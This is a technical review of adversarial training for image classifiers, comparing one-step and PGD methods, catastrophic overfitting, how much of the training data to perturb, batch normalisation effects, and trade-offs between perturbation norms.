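Keeping a network's parameters secret gives partial protection against the attacks that one-step training fails to stop. An attacker must then compute perturbations on another network and hope that they transfer, and in experiments from 2016 these attacks transferred worst. Of the FGSM images that fooled one Inception network at a budget of 16, 56% to 58% also fooled a copy trained from a different random start. The figure was 41% to 46% for the basic iterative method and only 13% to 15% for the iterated least-likely-class attack.

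Kurakin and colleagues also trained on iterative perturbations but saw no benefit, which they thought might be due to the size of their network. That result has not held up. PGD training, an iterative method from Mądry and colleagues, became the standard, and research since then has focused on getting the same robustness with less computing time.

### Sudden collapse in one-step training

The main obstacle is catastrophic overfitting. *SORA*, a 2026 paper on fast adversarial training, describes it as a drop to 0% accuracy against multi-step attacks within a few epochs, while accuracy against FGSM rises sharply. Measuring accuracy only against the training attack therefore makes a failing run look successful.

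Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at a budget of 8/255, saving the weights every 100 batches to follow the event more closely than once per epoch. Between two saves, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions, which is 1 when they agree and 0 when they are perpendicular, fell from 0.82 to 0.00. The gradient at the clean image no longer pointed towards the errors (gradient masking). FGSM still perturbed each image, but the perturbations had become harmless, so the network was in effect training on clean data.

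*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) interprets catastrophic overfitting as overfitting to a trigger. In a backdoor attack, someone plants a pattern, the trigger, in the training data, and the network learns to respond to it instead of the picture. On this account, FGSM accidentally adds a trigger to the training data, so catastrophic overfitting is closely related to label leaking.

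The oldest of the successful remedies, from 2020, is a random start. The method draws a random δ₀ within the budget, takes the gradient there, and clips the result:

$$\delta=\mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta_0+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_xL(\theta,x+\delta_0,y))\big)$$

The perturbation is then less predictable, and distorting the gradient at one point no longer protects the network. N-FGSM (2022) starts from larger noise and, as *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) explains, leaves out the clipping. GradAlign adds a penalty when the gradients at neighbouring points differ, which addresses the problem directly but takes a lot of extra computation. NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. LIET (2025) removes label information during training.

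Results for these methods used to be hard to compare because each paper used its own network and training schedule. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than twenty of them and trained each three times for 100 epochs, on the same networks and without extra data. The table gives some of their results, with accuracies as percentages. AutoAttack is a fixed set of strong attacks that needs no tuning.

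| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | Minutes on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2 | 37.3 | 16.6 | 33 |
| FGSM with random start | 77.7 | 43.1 | 21.4 | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6 | 47.8 | 24.9 | 32 |
| GradAlign | 79.4 | 48.0 | 25.4 | 94 |
| NuAT | 81.0 | 50.1 | 14.4 | 49 |
| LIET | 80.7 | 50.0 | 26.6 | 43 |
| PGD | 85.4 | 44.3 | 21.4 | 116 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.4 | 50.5 | 26.9 | 117 |

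Plain FGSM doesn't score near zero here because Pan and Yao keep the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under PGD, so if a run collapses, they use a checkpoint from before the collapse. Adding a random start helps on average but not reliably. With it, AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 5.3 points across the three runs.

Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods match or surpass PGD training. These methods beat the plain PGD row by a wide margin, but Pan and Yao say they gave every method weight averaging (which keeps a running average of the weights over training), so the last row is the fairer comparison. Against that row, the best one-step methods fall just short on both CIFAR sets, while on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set, LIET is slightly ahead with 19.9% against 19.8%. Using the best one-step methods therefore lowers robust accuracy by half a point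 at most and cuts training time by more than half. The choice of method matters, though, because NuAT was the best one-step method on CIFAR-10 but the worst in the whole benchmark on CIFAR-100.

Pan's own remedy uses the same weight averaging. In his FGSM run, the averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD while the current weights' accuracy collapsed. He therefore resets the current weights to the average whenever validation accuracy under PGD drops more than 8 points below its best value. Combined with a one-step method that penalises differences between clean and perturbed outputs, this gave 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, matching PGD training with weight averaging in about half the time.

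The evidence for the reset itself is weak. It was triggered in only one of the four CIFAR-10 runs and in none on the other datasets, so most of the accuracy comes from the underlying method. In that run, final accuracy was 50.6% with a threshold of 8 points and 7.9% with a threshold of 10. Pan points out that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset also can't save plain FGSM, whose average eventually drifts away too.

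All of this concerns training from scratch. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports that FGSM is surprisingly stable when used to fine-tune a pretrained network, so someone who only fine-tunes may not need these remedies.

### A competition over training data

These methods recompute the perturbations during training. A practitioner who controls only the data has to choose a method for generating a stored set instead. The best-documented case is the data-centric robust learning competition at AAAI 2022, hosted by Alibaba Group and Tsinghua University. *Exploiting the Potential of Datasets* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the organisers fixed the networks, while entrants supplied an altered version of CIFAR-10 with at most 50,000 images and could adjust the optimiser's settings. The first stage had 3,691 participants and used ResNet50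 and DenseNet121. The second had 50 participants and used WideResNet and PreActResNet18.

The organisers tested the trained networks on hidden sets of clean, corrupted and adversarial images. The score was the unweighted mean of the three accuracies, averaged over the two networks. Clean images made up only 4.55% of the second-stage test images but counted for a third of the score.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Efficient Data-Centric Robust Machine Learning with Noise-based Augmentation*, compared generators by building training sets of 50,000 images, using one method to alter every image in a set. For FGSM and PGD, they computed the perturbations against a network they had trained on clean images. The first three columns of figures show PreActResNet18's accuracy in percent, and the last shows the competition score over both networks.

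| Training images | Clean test | Corrupted test | Adversarial test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.2 | 63.5 | 37.2 | 66.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 93.9 | 69.7 | 64.3 | 76.1 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 96.4 | 71.6 | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 38.9 | 23.5 | 27.6 | 33.5 |
| FGSM, 12/255 | 29.9 | 19.8 | 21.5 | 24.0 |
| FGSM, 16/255 | 18.7 | 14.2 | 15.9 | 18.2 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 73.0 | 44.1 | 78.6 | 70.6 |
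| PGD, 12/255 | 61.2 | 41.8 | 75.0 | 63.4 |
| PGD, 16/255 | 45.8 | 38.2 | 69.2 | 54.6 |

Training on stored FGSM images gave worse results than training on clean images for every kind of test image, even adversarial ones. Liu and colleagues argue that a single large step produces a weak attack with conspicuous changes, so the images lose clean features and training on them adds little robustness. They call this adversarial under-fitting.

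Label leaking is another possible explanation, which they didn't test. All 50,000 training images were perturbed using the same fixed network and each image's correct label. A new network could learn to infer the label from the perturbation, and would then do poorly on test images without it. That would explain the 38.9% accuracy on clean images, and why accuracy falls steadily as the budget grows and the pattern becomes easier to detect. Measuring accuracy on held-out images with the same FGSM perturbation would help test this, because label leaking should make that accuracy very high.

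There's little reason to use FGSM to generate a stored set of perturbed images. Its advantage is speed, which matters less when the attack runs only once. Running 20 PGD steps on 50,000 images takes about as many gradient computations as 20 epochs of training, and Liu and colleagues trained for 185 epochs.

Gaussian noise raised accuracy on adversarial images from 37.2% to 64.3%, a far better result than Kurakin and colleagues' experiment would suggest. Two differences probably contributed. The competition's adversarial images were transferred attacks generated from an ensemble of other networks, so they were not the worst case for the network under test. The noise was also much stronger, with a standard deviation of about 18 pixel levels, compared with at most 8 for Kurakin and colleagues' normal noise.

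### Which generator wins for which mixture of test images?

No generator in the table is best everywhere, so the choice depends on how often adversarial inputs will arrive. Let a be the share of adversarial images in use, and split the rest equally between clean and corrupted ones. A generator with accuracies C, K and R on clean, corrupted and adversarial images then has an expected accuracy of

$$\mathrm{Acc}(a)=(1-a)\,\frac{C+K}{2}+a\,R$$

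For PreActResNet18 the mean of the clean and corrupted accuracies is 84.0% with salt-and-pepper noise, 81.8% with Gaussian noise and 58.6% with PGD at 8/255. (Training on clean images gives 81.4%, so it never wins under this split.) Salt-and-pepper noise starts 2.2 points ahead of Gaussian noise but is 10.2 points behind on adversarial images. The two are level when

$$2.2\,(1-a)=10.2\,a,\qquad a\approx 0.18$$

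Gaussian noise leads PGD by 23.3 points on the other images and trails it by 14.3 on adversarial ones, so the two tie when the adversarial share of the test images is 23.3/(23.3 + 14.3), or about 62%. Of these generators, salt-and-pepper noise is therefore best when fewer than about 18% of the test images are adversarial, Gaussian noise is best from 18% to 62%, and PGD at 8/255 is best above that.

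The lower threshold is fairly stable. If every non-adversarial image is clean, it moves only to 20%, although training on unaltered images is then best below 14%. The upper threshold depends heavily on the network. WideResNet loses less accuracy on clean and corrupted images when it trains on PGD data (its accuracies are 87.8% and 59.9%), and the same calculation makes PGD the best choice from 34% upwards. For someone who doesn't know the share of adversarial images, Gaussian noise is the safer of the two random noises because, on PreActResNet18, it's never more than 2.2 points behind salt-and-pepper noise and can be 10 points ahead.

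I would not apply these percentages to another system, but the method is easy to reuse because it requires only three accuracies for each candidate.

Liu and colleagues computed the PGD perturbations against a clean-trained network and never updated them, so the resulting 78.6% is accuracy under transferred attacks. An attacker with access to the trained network could probably lower it much further, and it isn't comparable with the figures of around 50% under AutoAttack in Pan and Yao's benchmark. The table also has only one setting for each type of random noise: a variance of 0.005 for Gaussian noise and 40% of pixels for salt-and-pepper noise. A milder or stronger setting might shift the 18% threshold considerably. The table reports no spread across training runs, so it's hard to say how much of the 2.2-point lead is chance.

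The 99.2% clean accuracy suggests that the clean images weren't the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, on which the larger wide residual network of Di and colleagues reached only 96.9%. Zhong and colleagues found similarly high accuracies for most of their clean-trained networks and remark that the clean test images need not come from CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues say that they do come from its test set, though the organisers may have selected easy ones. Noisy training could reduce accuracy by a different amount on ordinary images.

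### Choosing the budget

Adding a safety margin by training with a larger budget than any attacker is likely to use can lower accuracy on both clean and adversarial images. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, raising the PGD budget from 8/255 to 16/255 cut PreActResNet18's accuracy from 73.0% to 45.8% on clean images and from 78.6% to 69.2% on adversarial images. WideResNet showed the same pattern. They tried no budget below 8/255, so the best value for this test set may be even lower.

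A budget that is too small has the opposite fault, and so does one that never varies. Kurakin and colleagues observed that a network trained with a fixed ε became robust only to that ε. They recommend drawing it at random for each training example. Their best results came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 8, cut off at 16 in either direction, with the sign dropped:

$$\varepsilon=|u|,\qquad u\sim\mathcal N(0,8^2)\ \text{restricted to}\ |u|\le 16$$

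About half of the draws fall below 5 levels and a little over a quarter exceed 8, so most training images stay close to the originals while some are perturbed by up to the maximum. After this training, the network's accuracy against one-step attacks was nearly the same at every test budget: 73.5% at 2 levels, 74.0% at 4, 74.5% at 8 and 73.9% at 16. The iterative results show that varying the budget doesn't make up for training with a weak attack.

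The test budget should be chosen first, based on what an attacker could change without altering the correct label or being caught. Kurakin and colleagues found that transfer rates rise with ε, so attackers who rely on transfer have a reason to use the largest ε they can. The training budget can then be tuned on validation images, starting at the test budget and trying smaller values. If the aim is clean accuracy instead of robustness, the best training budget can be very small. The smallest network in Xie and colleagues' AdvProp experiments did best with a budget of 1.

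Training with random noise also requires choosing its strength. Akbiyik (2019), in *Data Augmentation in Training CNNs*, compared the strengths of different noises using structural similarity, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. He trained a ResNet-18 on two ten-class subsets of ImageNet and found that a mean similarity of about 0.8 gave the best balance between clean accuracy and robustness to the noise. On those images this meant a Gaussian variance of 0.0016, or salt-and-pepper noise on about 1.3% of pixels. Akbiyik expects the rule to hold for all image classification, but his evidence is only 52 short training runs, and the 40% of pixels that worked for Liu and colleagues on CIFAR-10 is far from what the rule recommends. He also found, more usefully for choosing a generator, that Gaussian, speckle and Poisson noise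 were largely interchangeable in training, but that none of them gave enough protection against salt-and-pepper noise.

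## How much of the training data should be perturbed?

For random noise, perturbing about a tenth of the training images gives most of the available robustness to that noise. For adversarial perturbations computed in many steps, the evidence covers only cases where at least half the training data is perturbed. Perturbing half keeps more clean accuracy, while perturbing everything usually gives more robust accuracy. On ImageNet, networks trained on an even mixture of clean and perturbed images looked robust under attacks with few steps but lost most of that robustness under attacks with many steps. These findings all concern one perturbation type mixed with clean data.

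### The number of perturbed examples and their weight

A perturbed share of one half can mean half of the examples or half of the loss. Kurakin and colleagues use a batch loss that controls the two separately:

$$\frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\Big(\sum_{i\in \mathrm{clean}}L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\lambda\sum_{i\in \mathrm{adv}}L(\theta,x_i^{adv},y_i)\Big)$$

In a batch of m examples, k are adversarial, and each of these has weight λ relative to a clean example. Each adversarial example replaces its clean original, so the batch stays the same size. The adversarial examples carry a fraction λk/((m − k) + λk) of the total weight. With the paper's settings of m = 32, k = 16 and λ = 0.3, this fraction is 4.8/20.8, the 23% given in the first section.

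Different settings can give adversarial examples the same total weight in the loss. In a batch of 32, sixteen adversarial examples with λ = 1 have half of the weight, and so do four with λ = 7. Using four takes less compute, because with ten-step PGD a batch with k adversarial examples takes 32 + 10k gradient computations, which is 72 for k = 4 and 192 for k = 16. But an average over four examples is twice as noisy as an average over sixteen, so training may be less stable.

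Kurakin and colleagues varied k on ImageNet, using the one-step attack towards the least likely class for both training and testing. The table gives accuracies in percent, with budgets on the 0–255 scale. The values in the second column are correct if λ stayed at 0.3 in every row.

| Adversarial images out of 32 | Their weight in the loss | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
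| 0 | 0% | 78.2 | 31.5 | 27.8 | 29.7 |
| 4 | 4% | 78.3 | 71.7 | 69.4 | 65.8 |
| 8 | 9% | 78.1 | 73.2 | 72.6 | 70.5 |
| 16 | 23% | 77.6 | 73.8 | 76.1 | 75.4 |
| 24 | 47% | 77.1 | 73.0 | 76.2 | 76.0 |
| 32 | 100% | 76.3 | 73.4 | 75.9 | 75.8 |

They stopped at perturbing half the images because going further barely changed accuracy under attack, while clean accuracy kept falling and was another 1.3 points lower when every image was perturbed. Perturbing the first four images brings 95% of the largest gain in accuracy under attack at a perturbation budget of 2, 86% at 8 and 78% at 16, so larger perturbations seem to need a larger share of perturbed images.

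The main weakness of this table is that its test attack is one-step. One-step training gave almost no protection against iterative attacks, as the previous section explained, so the table shows how many perturbed examples a network needs to resist a fairly predictable change. It is little help in choosing the right share for PGD.

The timing of the perturbed examples matters a little too. Kurakin and colleagues tried training on only clean images for the first 10,000 to 40,000 of about 150,000 steps. Accuracy on clean images changed by at most 0.2 points, but the longer delays lowered accuracy under large perturbations by up to 4 points.

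*Adversarial Training Using FGSM Attack for Convolutional Neural Networks*, a more recent comparison by Mehra, Thakar and Tokekar, adds little. They trained small networks with FGSM shares of 40%, 50%, 70% and 75%, and favoured 40% and 50%. On MNIST with a budget of 0.05 (on a 0–1 scale), accuracy under FGSM was between 95.9% and 96.1% for the three larger shares. But their main score mixes clean and attacked test images in the same ratio as the training data, so each share is tested on a different mix. They used one random seed and no attack stronger than FGSM. On CIFAR-10, the attack also succeeded less often as its budget grew, when it should have succeeded more often. This could be a sign of label leaking.

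### Half or all, with PGD

Tsipras and colleagues compared half-and-half training with fully adversarial training, using PGD for both. They wanted to check that the drop in clean accuracy didn't come simply from leaving out clean images. Some of their ℓ∞ results, in percent:

| Dataset and budget | Clean, half | Clean, all | Robust, half | Robust, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 90.1 | 89.6 | 69.1 | 69.9 |
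| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 88.3 | 86.5 | 55.6 | 57.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 84.7 | 79.6 | 37.6 | 41.9 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 90.8 | 92.9 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.2 | 97.4 | 89.5 | 89.9 |

Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 gave 92.2% clean accuracy and at most 1% robust accuracy at these budgets. At 8/255, half-and-half training kept about nine tenths of the robust accuracy of fully adversarial training and recovered 5.1 of the 12.6 percentage points of clean accuracy that fully adversarial training lost. Tsipras and colleagues describe the trade between robust and clean accuracy as roughly proportional. Half-and-half training gives up little robust accuracy at a small budget, where the two methods hardly differ, and the trade is very favorable on MNIST at 0.3.

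At 8/255, half-and-half training gains 5.15 points on clean inputs and loses 4.37 on attacked ones, compared with perturbing everything. It therefore has the higher expected accuracy when attacks make up less than 5.15/(5.15 + 4.37), or 54%, of the inputs. The threshold is 44% at 4/255 and 37% at 2/255, though the last figure depends on differences of less than a point, which could easily be due to chance. According to these results, someone who cares only about attacked inputs should perturb everything on CIFAR-10.

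### Clean images on ImageNet

The same choice mattered much more in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (Xie and Yuille, 2019). Xie and Yuille trained a ResNet-152 on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale, using 30-step PGD to push each image towards a randomly chosen wrong class. They first paired every adversarial image with its clean original, then removed only the clean images in stages, so the perturbed share rose from 50% to 100%. Accuracies are in percent, and the last three columns differ only in the number of steps in the test attack.

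| Clean images kept | Perturbed share | Clean | 10 steps | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 78.0 | 56.2 | 35.6 | 20.9 |
| 80% | 56% | 77.4 | 56.8 | 39.6 | 20.3 |
| 60% | 63% | 75.5 | 54.6 | 40.3 | 15.3 |
| 40% | 71% | 73.9 | 54.1 | 40.2 | 29.1 |
| 20% | 83% | 68.0 | 54.6 | 40.6 | 32.1 |
| 0% | 100% | 62.3 | 52.5 | 41.7 | 39.2 |

Keeping all the clean images gives higher clean accuracy than removing them all (78.0% against 62.3%). It also gives higher robust accuracy under the 10-step attack (56.2% against 52.5%), but under the 2,000-step attack, removing them all nearly doubles robust accuracy, from 20.9% to 39.2%. Choosing the share of perturbed data based on the short attack would therefore have led to a less robust classifier.

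The longer attack is more reliable, because measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound and more steps bring it closer to the true value. When training used no clean images, accuracy had almost stopped falling by 500 steps, at 39.6%. When training included all the clean images, accuracy fell from 26.6% at 500 steps to 20.9% at 2,000 and might have fallen further. This continued drop looks like gradient masking, where a short attack misses many perturbations within the budget that the model misclassifies.

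As clean images are removed from training, accuracy under the long attack first drops, to 15.3% with 60% of them kept, and then rises. Xie and Yuille don't report how much results vary across training runs, so the dip may be chance. The effect of removing the final fifth of the clean images is clearer, as it raised robust accuracy by 7.1 points and lowered clean accuracy by 5.7.

Mixing is even riskier when the training attack is weak. With five PGD steps in training instead of 30, the model trained on the 50/50 mixture had 0.0% accuracy under the 2,000-step attack, while the model trained only on adversarial images had 35.9%.

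### How batch normalisation spoils the mixture

Xie and Yuille attribute most of this to batch normalisation, because statistics computed over a mixed batch suit neither clean nor adversarial images. The same problem led to AdvProp.

They tested this by keeping the even mixture and changing only the normalisation. Accuracy under the 2,000-step attack rose from 20.9% to 38.3% with separate normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images, and to 39.0% with group normalisation, which computes its statistics within each image. Because all three networks had the same share of clean images in training, this is strong evidence that the normalisation layer, rather than the clean images themselves, caused most of the 18-point loss of accuracy from keeping clean images.

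A network with separate layers for clean and adversarial images reaches 79.3% clean accuracy with its clean layers, but only 64.4% with the adversarial layers that make it robust. People using a deployed classifier don't know which inputs have been attacked, so they have to use one set of layers for every input. Group normalisation avoids this choice. A network that used it had 67.5% clean accuracy, 5.2 points more than with training on adversarial images alone, and its robust accuracy was only 0.2 points lower.

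Xie and Yuille found an exception on ImageNet, where training on an even mixture with ordinary batch normalisation held up under strong attacks when the perturbation budget was 8. They cite similar reports for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. They suggest that smaller perturbations and simpler images reduce the gap between the batch statistics of clean and perturbed data. This is consistent with Tsipras and colleagues' experiments, in which half-and-half training did only modest harm.

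This problem is also relevant to Kurakin and colleagues' advice to put clean and adversarial images in every batch, which they gave because their network used batch normalisation. They judged the mixture by a one-step attack, which could not have exposed the problem. A small λ doesn't help either, because batch normalisation counts every image equally, whatever its weight in the loss. If 16 of the 32 images in a batch are adversarial, the batch statistics are an even mix of clean and adversarial, even if the adversarial images carry only 23% of the loss.

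### Random noise needs only a small share

Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, made nine different shares of the CIFAR-10 training images noisy: 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. They used Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise and Gaussian blur, each at three strengths, and trained a ResNet-18 ten times for every setting. They tested each network on clean images and on images that all had the same noise as the noisy training images.

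Adding noise to 5% of the training images brought much of the gain in accuracy on noisy test images, and accuracy leveled off after about 10% (4,500 of the 45,000 training images). With salt-and-pepper noise on a fifth of the pixels, a network trained only on clean images classified about 25% of the noisy test images correctly, compared with about 91% for a network trained with 10% to 20% noisy images. Accuracy on clean images was about 92% after training with the mildest salt-and-pepper noise and about 91% after training with the strongest.

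For the strongest blur, the same small shares raised accuracy on blurred images from about 20% to above 80%. But accuracy on clean images dropped by around 20% as the proportion of strongly blurred training images increased. So a small share is enough, and it is also safer when the perturbation destroys detail.

These results show robustness to noise the network was trained on, and the test sets contained no adversarial images. The 10% figure may not apply to other kinds of corruption, since Akbiyik found that training on Gaussian noise gave too little protection against salt-and-pepper noise. The figure is, however, broadly consistent with the schedule Wiemann and colleagues used, in which one noisy epoch followed every five clean ones, so about 17% of the training images were noisy.

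### Why a small share works for noise but may not for attacks

How much the share matters depends on whether clean and perturbed examples pull the parameters in different directions. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, the clean loss is (θ − a)² and the perturbed loss is (θ − b)². Training with perturbed share ρ minimises

$$(1-\rho)(\theta-a)^2+\rho(\theta-b)^2,\qquad \theta^*=(1-\rho)a+\rho b$$

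and leaves a perturbed loss of (1 − ρ)²(b − a)². If a and b are equal, any share gives the same result. If they are 1 apart, a share of 5% leaves 90% of the perturbed loss that clean training would leave, a share of 50% leaves 25%, and only a share of 100% removes it.

Because a large network has many parameters and heavy random noise is easy to recognise, the network can learn to handle noisy and clean images differently, almost as if each kind had its own θ. The losses on clean and noisy images can then both become small for any share of noisy images above zero, and the share mainly affects how quickly the network learns. Noise also follows one fixed distribution, so a few thousand examples represent it well.

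An attacker can undo this separation. If a network treats images that look attacked differently from images that look clean, a strong attack can search for a perturbation that triggers the wrong treatment. The network then needs one rule that works for both kinds of image, so the conflict between clean and robust accuracy returns. This would explain why Xie and Yuille's mixtures resisted short attacks but failed under long ones, although they didn't test this explanation. One-step perturbations are closer to noise because they follow a simple rule that a network can learn to recognise, and perturbing four images out of 32 improved robustness substantially in Kurakin and colleagues' experiment.

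A strong attacker can also choose from far more perturbations than random examples can cover. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) provide the clearest evidence in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*. They let an attacker replace any words in a film review with similar ones, which gives the median review 10³¹ possible altered versions. They added four randomly altered copies of each training review, making 80% of the data perturbed, and then attacked the classifiers with a genetic algorithm that searches for harmful combinations of words. Under this attack, the best classifier had 35% accuracy, compared with less than 10% after ordinary training. They also tried between 1 and 64 copies of each review, or 50% to 98% of the data, but accuracy under attack never became high.

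A method that accounts for the worst combination reached 75%. On a second task with shorter texts, where the attacker had fewer words to change, randomly perturbed copies did nearly as well (71% against 75%). When the set of perturbations is very large, increasing the share of random examples can't replace searching for the worst case.

The smallest share of strong adversarial examples that would suffice is still uncertain. Neither Tsipras and colleagues nor Xie and Yuille trained with PGD on less than half of the images, so their results don't rule out that a quarter would be enough, particularly with group normalisation.

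### Setting a weight instead of a share

Another approach is to give every example both a clean term and a perturbed term and adjust only the weight between them. The method of Jia and colleagues works this way. For each word it takes a box that contains the numerical vectors of all the allowed substitutes, then passes the limits of these boxes through the network to get an upper bound U on the loss under any combination. Training minimises

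$$(1-\kappa)\,L(\theta,x,y)+\kappa\,U(\theta,x,y)$$

Varying κ from 0.01 to 1 traded clean accuracy for robust accuracy. The most robust of the resulting classifiers had 81% clean accuracy, compared with 89% for the same network after ordinary training.

For images, the best-known method of this kind is TRADES, from 2019. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, describe it as splitting the loss into a term for clean examples and a regulariser for robustness. If p(x) stands for the class probabilities that the network gives to x, its usual form is

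$$L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\delta\in S}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The second term penalizes changes in the output under perturbation without using the correct label, so only the clean term trains the classifier to make that output correct.

For the two-feature classifier from the first section, the clean loss is 0.51. The worst perturbation with a budget of 0.2 changes the probability of the correct label from 0.60 to 0.45, a divergence of 0.044. With β = 1, the second term adds little to the loss, while β = 6 raises the total to 0.78. The weight β in TRADES is not comparable with λ or κ because it multiplies a different quantity.

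A weight is easy to vary in small steps without changing the make-up of the batch. But training must compute an attack for every example, which takes more computing time than perturbing a smaller share would.

### Which examples to perturb

So far, the perturbed examples have been assumed to be a random selection, but Lee and colleagues found that the choice of examples matters. They ranked the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network misclassified them during training. When they ran PGD training without the 10,000 hardest images, robust accuracy rose from 51.8% to 53.4% and clean accuracy fell from 87.2% to 84.7%. Leaving out the 10,000 easiest images instead lowered robust accuracy to 49.7% and barely changed clean accuracy.

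Hard examples lie close to the boundary between classes, so the same perturbation affects them more. If a perturbation lowers a logistic classifier's score for the correct label by 0.6, the probability of the wrong label rises from 0.40 to 0.55 for an example with a score of 0.4, but only from 0.018 to 0.032 for one with a score of 4. The hard example's effect on the parameter update is proportional to its probability of the wrong label, so adversarial training gives it much more influence.

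That influence seems to produce memorisation. The network reached up to 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest images when Lee and colleagues included them in adversarial training, but got almost none of them right under attack when they were left out. Lee and colleagues also trained networks on only the 10,000 hardest images. Ordinary training gave 77.6% clean accuracy, almost as much as training on the 10,000 easiest, while PGD training gave 19.9% clean accuracy and a robust accuracy of 8.7%, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

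Hard images are therefore useful as clean examples but nearly useless as adversarial ones, at least on their own. Lee and colleagues' comparison doesn't test the obvious option of perturbing the easier images and leaving the hard ones clean, because it removed the hard images altogether. Their method keeps every image perturbed but softens the labels of the hard ones, so that the network is less likely to memorise them. Giving the hardest images a label weight of 0.9 instead of 1, with the remainder spread evenly over all the classes, raised robust accuracy about as much as removing them did and reduced clean accuracy less.

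In their experiments, robust accuracy improved until they had removed about 20% of the images and then declined, but the turning point changed with the perturbation budget. They therefore make the softening proportional to each image's difficulty, which avoids choosing a cut-off.

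## Why can robustness to one perturbation type weaken robustness to another?

A classifier can resist one attack by relying on features that the attack barely changes, but a second attack may change those features easily. In a simple statistical task, two attacks can each be resisted well by a separate classifier, yet no single classifier does better than guessing when its accuracy is averaged over the two attacks. The conflict is milder in trained image networks. Training on one perturbation type often gives much less protection against a second type than training on the second type directly, and in a few cases it makes the network more vulnerable to the second type.

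### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tramèr and Boneh reuse a classification task from Tsipras and colleagues. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label y with probability p, and d weak features, each with mean ηy and variance 1.

Take p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.02. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time. The sum of the weak features has mean 200y and standard deviation 100, so a classifier that uses the sign of the sum is right 97.7% of the time.

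An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 2η = 0.04 can shift every weak feature by 0.04 against the label. This moves the mean of their sum from 200y to −200y but barely changes the strong feature. An ℓ1 attack with a budget of 2 can change the strong feature from +1 to −1, but the same budget moves the sum of the weak features by only 2.

| Classifier | Clean | ℓ∞ attack, 0.04 | ℓ1 attack, 2 | Average over the attacks |
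|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% | 0% | 47.5% |
| Sum of weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% | 49.9% |
| Always answers +1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Tramèr and Boneh show in Theorem 1 that, with budgets of 2η in ℓ∞ and 2 in ℓ1, every classifier has an average error of at least one half over the two attacks. They call such pairs of perturbation types mutually exclusive perturbations.

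The proof compares two kinds of attacked input. In an input labelled +1, the ℓ∞ attack leaves the strong feature as it was and makes the weak features look like those of class −1. In an input labelled −1, an ℓ1 attack that reverses the strong feature produces the same combination, a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1. The two kinds of input have exactly the same distribution but opposite labels. Let a be the probability that the classifier answers +1 on them, and b the probability that it answers +1 on the mirror image (a strong feature typical of −1 and weak features typical of +1). Its accuracies under the two attacks are

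$$\mathrm{Acc}_\infty=\tfrac12(1+a-b),\qquad \mathrm{Acc}_1=\tfrac12(1+b-a)$$

and they always add up to 1. These are only two of the attacks within the budgets, so the worst case can be lower still. For example, always reversing the strong feature would correct the strong-feature classifier on the 5% of inputs it gets wrong. A better attack leaves those inputs alone, which gives the 0% in the table. Union accuracy can't exceed 50% either.

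### Why the norms favour different weights

Linear classifiers show the same conflict in their weights w. An attack with budget ε can lower the score for the correct label by at most

$$\ell_\infty:\ \varepsilon\|w\|_1,\qquad \ell_2:\ \varepsilon\|w\|_2,\qquad \ell_1:\ \varepsilon\max_i|w_i|$$

An ℓ∞ attack does ten times as much damage to a classifier with a hundred weights of 0.1 as to one with a single weight of 1. An ℓ1 attack does ten times as much damage to the single-weight classifier. Training against ℓ∞ attacks therefore favours a few large weights, while training against ℓ1 attacks favours many small ones. An ℓ2 attack lowers both classifiers' scores equally, so ℓ2 training doesn't favour either as strongly.

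Whether both kinds of robustness are possible also depends on the budgets. Tramèr and Boneh show this with a non-linear classifier for the same task. With the numbers used here, its score is

$$3\,\mathrm{sign}(x_0)+0.02\sum_{i=1}^{d}x_i$$

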